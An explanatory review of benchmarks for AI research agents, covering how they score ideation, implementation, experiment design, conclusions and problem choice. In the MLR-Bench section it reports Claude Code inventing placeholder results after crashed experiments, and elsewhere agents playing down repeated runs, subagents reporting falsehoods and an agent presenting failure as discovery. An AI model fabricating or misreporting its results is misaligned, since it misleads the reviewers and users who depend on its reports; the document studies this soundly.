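When an agent fails to beat a baseline, its idea may have been bad, or it may have implemented a good idea badly. Separating these explanations requires changing who provides the idea or who does the work. The experiments described above cover all four combinations:

| Who carries out the idea | AI idea | Human idea |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | MLRC-Bench, ResearchGym and InnovationEval in their normal form | MLRC-Bench with human ideas; InnovationEval with the SDPO paper |
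| People | The follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang | The same follow-up; the winning competition entries |

Agents given human ideas still did much worse than people had done with the same ideas, so implementation must account for part of the weakness. In MLRC-Bench, GPT-4o closed only 3.5% of the gap even with ideas from leading papers and top entries. The best agent in that benchmark, gemini-exp-1206, fixed only 17.2% of the errors it encountered when running code, which is further evidence of weak implementation. InnovationEval suggests that some of this problem remains in 2026. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as generating them, is still a bottleneck.

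The follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang shows that the ideas can also be at fault. Human researchers carried out both the AI ideas and the human ones, so poor AI programming can't explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell more. But the experiment used an older model, so simply combining its result with InnovationEval's wouldn't show how much of a modern agent's failure comes from its ideas and how much from its programming.

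Li and colleagues found that agents were fairly reliable at execution, which seems at first to conflict with Owen and Bye. They gave each model three scores between 0 and 1. "Solution framing" measures how good a result the agent's chosen directions lead to and how quickly. Despite its name, it concerns choosing a method, not framing the problem. "Execution" measures whether the agent's changes produce a correct, working program. "Feedback control" measures whether the agent keeps its best results and recovers from setbacks.

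| | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.473 | 0.612 |
| Execution | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Feedback control | 0.772 | 0.928 |

A training method can run without errors and still work badly because of poor settings or a subtle mistake. The program would then get a good execution score, but its weak results would lower the solution framing score even if the idea was excellent. These figures show that agents can usually deliver working code, but the remaining weakness may not lie in the ideas.

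Agents can also abandon a good idea too early, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO. The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data. In both cases, the agents had reasonable ideas and could write code for them, but misjudged what an early failure meant.

Ideas also improve as agents learn from failed attempts. Li and colleagues made two copies of each run near its halfway point. In one, the agent continued normally. In the other, it kept its current solution but lost its notes and its memory of earlier experiments. For six of the seven models, the next version of the solution scored higher on average when the agent kept its notes and memory, by between 0.036 and 0.145. Occasionally they did harm by preserving a wrong conclusion. *AutoLab*, which tested 17 models, likewise found that persistence in testing and revising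 predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt. Judging a single written proposal evaluates only that first attempt.

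## Designing experiments, drawing conclusions and writing reports

The benchmarks in the previous three sections don't separately score how well an agent plans experiments or whether its conclusions are sound. Other benchmarks give the agent a question but no plan, or have it write a whole paper for review.

### Rediscovering a published finding

*FIRE-Bench* tests whether agents can rediscover published results. Each of its 30 main tasks comes from a 2024 or 2025 conference paper about how language models behave. In one of these papers, language models answered questions about a long text most accurately when the relevant information was at the start or the end, and least accurately when it was in the middle. The agent receives only the question of how accuracy depends on position, the datasets to use and the way to measure success. It has to plan and run the experiment, then write a conclusion.

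To find suitable questions, the designers had GPT-5 Pro turn each paper into a "research-problem tree". The root is the paper's overall question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is a specific experiment with a dataset, a method and a way to evaluate the result. The designers picked a leaf that corresponds to one of the paper's main figures or tables, and used the question one level above it as the task.

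In the invented project on long documents, the broadest question might be how to process long documents with less compute. A narrower question might be whether a model needs to attend to every word. The experiment would then compare full attention with attention to a chosen quarter of the words and attention to a random quarter. An agent given this experiment would only have to carry out the researcher's plan, as in PaperBench, but an agent given only the narrower question would have to think of the random control itself.

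FIRE-Bench grades only the agent's conclusion. GPT-5.2 breaks the conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that agree with the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a paper makes four claims and an agent makes five, three of which each match a different claim in the paper. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100.

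In runs from August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.7 and Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Results often varied widely between runs of the same task. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would produce. These agents are now more than a year old, so the reasons they failed are more useful than their scores.

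The designers had a language model read the agents' records and trace each wrong or missing claim to planning, implementation, execution or the conclusion, then checked the results themselves. Planning and conclusions accounted for most of the errors in all four agents they tested.

One task comes from a study of racial bias in medical predictions. The researchers first removed every sign of race from patients' notes and recorded the model's predictions. They then added a race label to the same notes and looked for changes. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained clues about the patient's race, so even bug-free code couldn't have isolated the effect of the label. Two agents scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

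Grading against a published finding could penalize an agent for a true discovery that the paper didn't report. The designers therefore sorted the agents' claims that didn't match the finding. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives, depending on the agent, and most either contradicted the paper or didn't address the question. This check assumes that the paper is right, but it suggests that agents rarely lose credit for good work.

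Planning may appear so important partly because FIRE-Bench uses papers whose experiments need little computing. Three of the agents were also tested on ten further tasks about computer vision and neural networks. Their average scores fell below 25, and on the tasks that needed more computing, the main problems became implementation and execution. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper on their own, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. Planning seems to be the main obstacle when an experiment is easy to run, but not necessarily otherwise.

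### Grading each phase of an experiment

*EXP-Bench* gives agents more help but grades their work in more detail. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers. For each task, the agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the important scripts removed. It gets four marks:

- **Design:** whether it identified the right variables, constants and procedure.
- **Implementation:** whether its code contains the necessary parts.
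- **Execution:** whether the code runs on a fresh system and produces the expected output.
- **Conclusion:** whether its answer to the question is correct.

An LLM judge scores design, implementation and conclusion by comparing the agent's work with the original. Execution takes so long to check that the researchers checked it for only some tasks. The table shows results from 2025 for two models in the OpenHands scaffold, with up to 40 minutes per task.

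| Model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |

o3-mini scored higher for its conclusions than for running code, because an agent can write a plausible conclusion without a valid experiment behind it. The researchers therefore also report how often agents get both the design and the conclusion right. FIRE-Bench doesn't have this safeguard, so an agent that guesses or remembers a finding gets full credit. Its designers looked for signs of memory by comparing papers published before and after the models' training data ended. They found no consistent advantage for the older papers, but the groups were small.

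Missing code tops EXP-Bench's list of faults, which doesn't necessarily contradict FIRE-Bench's emphasis on planning. The percentages in the list add up to more than 170%, so they can't be shares of a single total, and they don't show whether agents failed more often at implementation than at design. EXP-Bench also gives agents an outline of the method, which leaves them less planning to get wrong.

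The design score has a weakness too, because the judge compares the agent's plan with one published plan. EXP-Bench counts additions to the original experiment, such as an extra type of model, as errors. Some of these additions are pointless, but others could make an experiment more convincing. FIRE-Bench accepts any design that leads to the right conclusion, but it does not score the design itself.

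### Separating planning from programming

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures planning by its results. It divides the work between two agents. The model being tested is the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets their results but cannot write or run the code. The other agent, the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8, which carries out each experiment and sends back a report. Since every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in their scores can't come from differences in programming skill.

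TasteVal is meant to measure research taste, the judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. It covers only the judgment about experiments, because the designers choose the problem.

The eight tasks are secret so that future models can't learn the solutions in training. They include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one other task as an example, in which the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the chosen text, and the score is the model's average error across the languages.

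The Researcher has to decide, for example, how to filter out spam and how often to repeat the Zulu text, since there are only about 12 million tokens of it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the first experiment uses no filter and gives each language an equal share, as a baseline for judging later changes.

Each attempt can use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours. The Researcher can see its score on a practice set but not on the final test.

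Twenty-four human experts also took the Researcher's role, with at least two on each task. They had the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main score is called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

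Both figures are the time taken to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model needed all 40 hours to reach a final score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers over six runs per task and over the tasks.

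Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The experts had a small advantage because their figure comes from the best attempt, while the models' figures are averages.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months. The recent acceleration is therefore mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

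The multiplier reflects ideation and analysis as well as experiment design, but excludes implementation. Thinking of a better filter for web pages is ideation, and a model that happens to try the best filter first gets as much credit as one that finds it through careful comparisons. Analysis affects the multiplier because a model that misreads a result wastes hours on the wrong follow-up.

Splitting the work between the two agents doesn't seem to hurt models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did its own programming, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as when it worked through the Coder.

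In the records they read, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores vary by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and so rarely dropped an idea partway through.

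The study also compares the AI systems with human experts, which Li and colleagues' work on originality did not do. A language model sorted 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a component in some important way. Failing to invent a new component within 40 GPU hours is therefore not a weakness specific to AI.

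Planning is easier in these tasks than in much real research, because each experiment soon produces a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the metric and the practice set in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen the metric, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models. But the results fit the idea that the models succeed partly because they have a reliable measure of progress.

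### Papers graded by language models

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires a complete paper, while TasteVal requires no written report. Its 201 tasks come from workshops at machine learning conferences. Each task describes a workshop and its topics, such as how to build trust in language models. The agent has to come up with an idea, develop it into a proposal, carry out experiments and write the paper.

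An agent can do the whole project, or the stages can be tested separately. In the separate writing test, the agent only has to write up the results of an experiment that another agent has run. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate the paper from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity, completeness and soundness, and give it an overall score.

Experiments are expensive, so Chen and colleagues ran the later stages on only ten of the 201 tasks. The table shows some of the ratings for complete projects. Each model produced the idea, proposal and paper, while Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the experiments.

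| Model | Clarity | Novelty | Soundness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.75 | 7.10 | 4.05 | 4.70 |
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 6.90 | 3.80 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.40 | 6.75 | 3.35 | 3.75 |

The papers were clear but unsound, largely because Claude Code reported results based on invented or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks. Often, after its experiment crashed, it made up plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to.

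Human reviewers noticed some of the invented results. One pointed out that a random method should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The LLM judges caught more cases because they also looked at the code and the record of what the agent had run. A reviewer who sees only a well-written paper can easily miss such fabrication.

Chen and colleagues checked the judges by having two human experts review each paper. The judges' scores differed from the experts' scores by about as much as the experts' differed from each other. This supports the judges only modestly, since a small study can miss real differences and human reviewers often disagree. One judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also assessing its own work, and it rated Claude Code's experiments significantly higher than Gemini did. This could be an example of models' bias towards their own output, which Kong and colleagues describe.

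These results are from early 2025, and newer agents may invent data less often. But a report can mislead without invented data, as in InnovationEval, where agents played down or left out their repeated runs.

Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

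### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues propose giving an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then asking the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers know the subject unusually well because they have spent months on the same question.

The two trials on unpublished papers mentioned earlier were shadow evaluations. Their questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026:

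- **Personas:** can the stable patterns in a language model's behaviour be broken down into separate traits, and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)?
- **TabPFN:** can a detector raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data? The detector doesn't know the right answers for the new data, and it has to ignore harmless changes such as a different scale of measurement.

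The original authors wrote these questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents still had to choose the data, the experiments and the evidence that would settle each question.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional GPU credit, and web access. Each could also get reviews of its drafts from a copy of itself and three external AI tools. People intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, add the sixth day, and ask for more readable versions of the papers.

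The reviewers used a NeurIPS form and rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did fairly well in the early stages. Their literature searches impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the finished papers made little use of what the agents had read, citing 16 and 36 works, while the original papers cited 52 and 69.

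The agents also did nearly all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU setups and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Experiment design was much weaker. The agents dropped ideas after testing them on poor data, and they also stopped exploring too early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left.

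The agents also drew conclusions that their experiments could not support. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and claimed that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The writing was poor too. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute described the Personas paper as "dense and heavily hedged". Its main text had no figures, while the original had 15. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review.

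The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviews don't show that the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because they might have rejected any paper.

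Unlike the agents in MLR-Bench, these agents did not hide or invent results in their final papers. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a subagent (a copy of the model working on part of the project) reported something false, but the main agent caught the error. The improvement could come from the newer model, the larger budget or the instruction to double-check subagents' work, and the study can't separate their effects.

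### How much the two rejections show

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and that the reviewers may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Reviewers from both original teams are co-authors of the study. The study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say that their doubts could influence how they conduct the research, and that they would like people who disagree with them to join future evaluations.

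These biases could have lowered the scores somewhat, but they can't explain the missing figures or the unjustified generalization from a few failed signals to all possible ones. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that other experts can judge for themselves.

The task required the agents to submit a paper and did not let them simply report that they had failed. This may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a discovery.

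They also had far less time than the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This argument is weaker for a third run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the TabPFN question in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Sol spent the whole budget in just over two days and had little left for its main experiments. It used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, which the Opus agent had mostly avoided, but still didn't make a novel contribution. The similar outcome suggests that the failures aren't specific to one model or scaffold.

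Opus 4.8 came close to expert level in TasteVal but designed poor experiments in the shadow evaluations. The most likely reason is that TasteVal supplies the data and a score to improve, while in the shadow evaluations the agent had to decide which data would be a fair test and what would count as an answer. Agents may be good at planning towards a known measure of success but much worse at choosing one. The evidence is limited because the two studies differ in many other ways, but TasteVal scores fell when the metric was hidden, which is consistent with this explanation.

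### Which stages earn marks

The labels in this table are an interpretation of the task designs. "Joint" means that a single mark covers several stages.

| Stage | FIRE-Bench | EXP-Bench | TasteVal | MLR-Bench | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Required, significance rated | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Mostly supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Scored (joint, in the proposal) | Partly supplied |
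| Literature review | Open | Open | Open | Open | Required |
| Ideation | Open | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored | Scored (as originality) |
| Experiment design | Required | Scored, outline supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint, in the proposal) | Scored (joint, as quality) |
| Implementation | Required | Scored | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Required |
| Running experiments | Required | Scored | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Required |
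| Analysis | Scored | Scored | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint, as quality) |
| Reporting | Short conclusion only | Short conclusion only | Open | Scored | Scored (as clarity) |

FIRE-Bench grades only the conclusion, so it scores analysis but not experiment design. Its "required" labels are valid only if the agent doesn't already know the published finding.

MLR-Bench's separate writing test comes closest to grading reporting alone, because every model writes up the same experiments, but the quality of those experiments can still affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's papers scored 8.05 for clarity but only 6.60 overall, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the weak experiments may have lowered the overall scores.

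MLR-Bench and the shadow evaluations also rate complete projects for clarity, but their overall grades combine the writing with everything else. The overall grade alone is therefore a poor measure of the writing. In MLR-Bench, for example, o4-mini's complete papers scored 7.65 for clarity but 3.95 overall.

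## Choosing and framing a research problem

Nearly every benchmark described so far starts from a problem that somebody else chose. Even in the shadow evaluations, the original authors wrote the question. MLR-Bench is a partial exception, because its agents come up with an idea within a workshop's topics. Three benchmarks published between August and November 2026, TASTE, rTaste and IdeaTaste, test more directly whether AI systems can judge what is worth studying, but they don't all measure the same ability. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the choice of problems as part of research taste, although TasteVal fixes the problems.

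### Four kinds of choice

The researcher in the invented project on long documents might face four different tasks when deciding what to work on:

- **Ranking given proposals:** Her manager shows her one plan to make long documents cheaper and another to reduce arithmetic mistakes, and asks which is better.
- **Choosing what to test next from a given paper:** She reads a new paper about attending to fewer words and decides to check whether its method also works on computer code.
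- **Choosing a problem within a field:** She works on language models and decides that the cost of long documents is the problem to tackle.
- **Setting a long-term agenda:** She decides that her group will spend five years making language models cheaper to run, which projects come first, and what would persuade her to stop.

Someone could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. A researcher can rank two proposals without being able to think of either. Choosing a problem within a field means finding candidates without a particular paper to suggest nearby questions. Setting an agenda also involves considering how projects depend on each other, since one may be worth doing only because it makes a later one possible.

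Problem framing is different from all four, because it starts after the choice. Suppose a researcher has decided to ask whether training on computer code makes language models better at reasoning. She could frame this vague question well or badly:

| | Badly framed | Well framed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two existing models from different companies, one of which saw more code | Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, with code making up a fifth of it for one model and none for the other |
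| Measure of success | Score on a programming test | Share of logic puzzles solved, all written in everyday English |
| Claim | The model that saw more code does better | Code raises the share by at least five percentage points, averaged over five training runs |

The badly framed version cannot answer the question, because the two companies' models differ in many ways besides their training on code, and that training would help on a programming test even if it did nothing for reasoning. The well-framed version covers only one kind of reasoning, but either outcome would be evidence about the original question. Both versions address the same problem, so a benchmark that grades only the choice of problem would score them equally.

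### Ranking proposals: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. A model reads two proposals and estimates the probability that each is the one the researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in the benchmark. The team started with 93 proposals written by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and had Opus infer the questions that might have motivated them. Opus then wrote new proposals to answer those questions and others that the team added.

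Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone and had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points between the two scores, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

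The 77% is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore picked a score for each proposal at random from those given by researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, up from 48% when it had less time to reason. No other model did clearly better than chance, but with so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

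Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to prefer whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but it seems to have done worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

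TASTE judges correctness by expert preference, which may be wrong. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could settle some of these, but nobody carried out the proposals. In another 21%, they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the text. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the resources allowed were too limited for a considered opinion, which is a reasonable worry at six minutes per proposal.

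A model could also score well on the benchmark by learning which techniques were popular at the two organisations the ten researchers came from, without understanding why a proposal was good. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past preferences, the models often checked which techniques particular researchers liked. The filtering also favours clear-cut cases. Odd but promising proposals are less likely to produce confident judgments and wide gaps in scores, so the benchmark probably contains few of the choices where good taste matters most.

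*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses peer review as its standard. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes the models in that study as strongly biased towards approval. But a proposal can have sound methods and still address a question that isn't worth asking.

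### Choosing what to test next: rTaste

rTaste requires agents to come up with experiments as well as judge them. Kanke gave six models seven papers about language processing, all of them first made public in August or September 2026. Each test had five steps:

1. The agent reads a paper and its code, searches the literature and proposes five small experiments that could show whether a direction deserves a larger study.
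2. For each experiment, it writes down a hypothesis and a measurable result, such as an improvement of at least five points.
3. It estimates the probability of each result and ranks the experiments from most to least worth pursuing.
4. A separate agent carries out every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU.
5. Three language models judge whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was.

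Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies that drafted and criticised proposals. One run produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request. The other 83 produced 415 experiments, and the separate agents completed 412 of them. Three AI reviewers then sorted these by their relation to the original paper:

| What the experiment does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
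| Builds on the paper | 271 | 66% |
| Checks one of its claims | 99 | 24% |
| Opens a new direction | 19 | 5% |
| Reruns, varies or explains a result | 14 | 3% |
| No two reviewers agreed | 9 | 2% |

The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. To test how obvious the experiments were, Kanke had each model read only the paper and list ten follow-up experiments, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched one on these lists. For a paper about generating text faster, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

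Kanke had no human comparison, so the 5% figure doesn't show that agents are worse than people at opening new directions. Human researchers who start from a paper may also mostly build on it. The agents also had to propose experiments that another agent could finish in 45 minutes, which ruled out many ambitious ideas.

The agents were not clearly good at choosing among their own experiments. Their top choice was the one the judges valued most in 38% of runs, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent wrote first did about as well, with a difference of three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). In 47% of runs, the agent's top choice was the experiment it had written first, and agents tended to write their obvious experiments first.

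Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192. Forecasting from only the rate at which results occurred for the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. However, a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well, so the agents' reading of the code and literature gave them no measurable advantage.

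Unlike TASTE, rTaste can show whether an agent ranked a good experiment last, because every experiment was run. rTaste's standard still depends on opinion, since an experiment's result doesn't establish whether the question was worth asking. Language models judged that after seeing the results, and two of the three judges were also among the models being tested.

The judges also seemed to favour safe choices. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and they preferred sound experiments whose predictions had come true, mostly because the evidence was clearer. An agent could therefore get a high mark for its top choice by picking a predictable test that any reader of the paper would suggest.

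### Choosing a problem within a field: IdeaTaste

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a whole research area instead of a single paper. The four areas are machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents search a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. The benchmark compares the proposals with papers that researchers in the same area published between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

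The first comparison looks at what the proposals cite:

citation similarity = papers cited by both / papers cited by either

If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 30, and they have 10 in common, the similarity is 10/40, or 0.25. The second comparison is of ideas. A language model summarises each proposal and paper in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then checks which parts of each published paper appear in at least one of the most similar proposals.

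People working independently rarely write the same paper, so expecting a perfect match is unrealistic. Zhong, Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the 2026 papers with one another and used the result as the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas.

The score for ideas says less about problem selection than it seems to. Rare matches count for more, according to this formula:

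weight of a part = −log₂(p)

Here p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on a given part. In automated research, p is 19.1% for the problem and 3.0% for the research plan, which gives them weights of 2.4 and 5.1. Across all five parts, the problem makes up only about 18% of the total weight, while the approach and plan together make up about 71%. An agent that chose the same problems as researchers but solved them differently would therefore get a low score.

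The results for separate parts are more informative. For each part, this table shows the share of published papers in automated research that had a match. The agents received a broad topic but had to choose the problem themselves.

| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
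| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.4% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Zhong, Xu and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with turning research directions into concrete approaches, and less with finding directions. The table only partly supports this. DeepSeek falls further behind people on approaches and plans than on problems, but even on problems its match rate is less than a fifth of the human rate. Llama is slightly closer to the human rate on approaches than on problems.

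In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents wrote as many proposals about automated research as there were published papers on the subject. The papers covered 200 different tasks. The proposals covered only 36 when the agents could work on anything in the area, 125 when the designers assigned topics, and 192 when the agents could also read one another's proposals. Much of the variety therefore came from the designers' topics rather than the agents' own choices.

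This lack of variety doesn't necessarily mean that each choice was poor. If someone asked a thousand copies of one researcher to name the most important problem, most would probably give the same answer. But the lack of variety would matter if many laboratories used the same model to choose their projects, because they could all work on the same few problems.

Later literature is also a poor standard for judging the choice of a problem. A proposal on a crowded problem can match many papers, while one on a neglected problem may match none, so the score favours popular problems. This standard could miss work like that of the physicist Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the established theory. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it eventually won him a Nobel Prize. A proposal to study such patterns would probably have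 matched nothing that crystallographers published over the next eight months.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues tested whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities by having 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which was which. Proposals that matched a paper averaged 54 out of 100 for expected success, and unmatched ones averaged 47. Zhong, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, but overall ratings hardly differed, at 39 and 38. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, which could have influenced their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they worked.

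In the reviews, models that matched more human ideas did not always receive higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but its proposals received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its proposals received 46.9, close to the published papers' 49.5.

### Looking for tests of framing

None of these benchmarks scores framing separately. rTaste comes closest, because the agent has to turn its hypothesis into a measurable test before seeing any results. In one case, four runs tested whether a language model's own mistakes harm the rest of its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four experiments supported the hypothesis, but only three passed the test the agent had set. The agent had required a difference of five percentage points in those three runs and eight in the fourth.

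Some models also set stricter standards than others. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a result to clear the threshold by more than its margin of error. Their predictions came true in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A benchmark that counted successful predictions would therefore reward agents for setting easier tests.

A better measure of framing might be whether an experiment gives useful evidence about its hypothesis. In rTaste, experiments by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound as often as those by GPT-6.1 Sol. But reviewers found the evidence informative in 38% of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's. Poor framing could explain this gap, since an experiment can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Poor experiment design could also explain it, and rTaste does not separate the two.

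The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues also require some framing, but reviewers give one mark for quality that covers the framing, experiments and conclusions together, so the mark can't show how well the agent framed the question.

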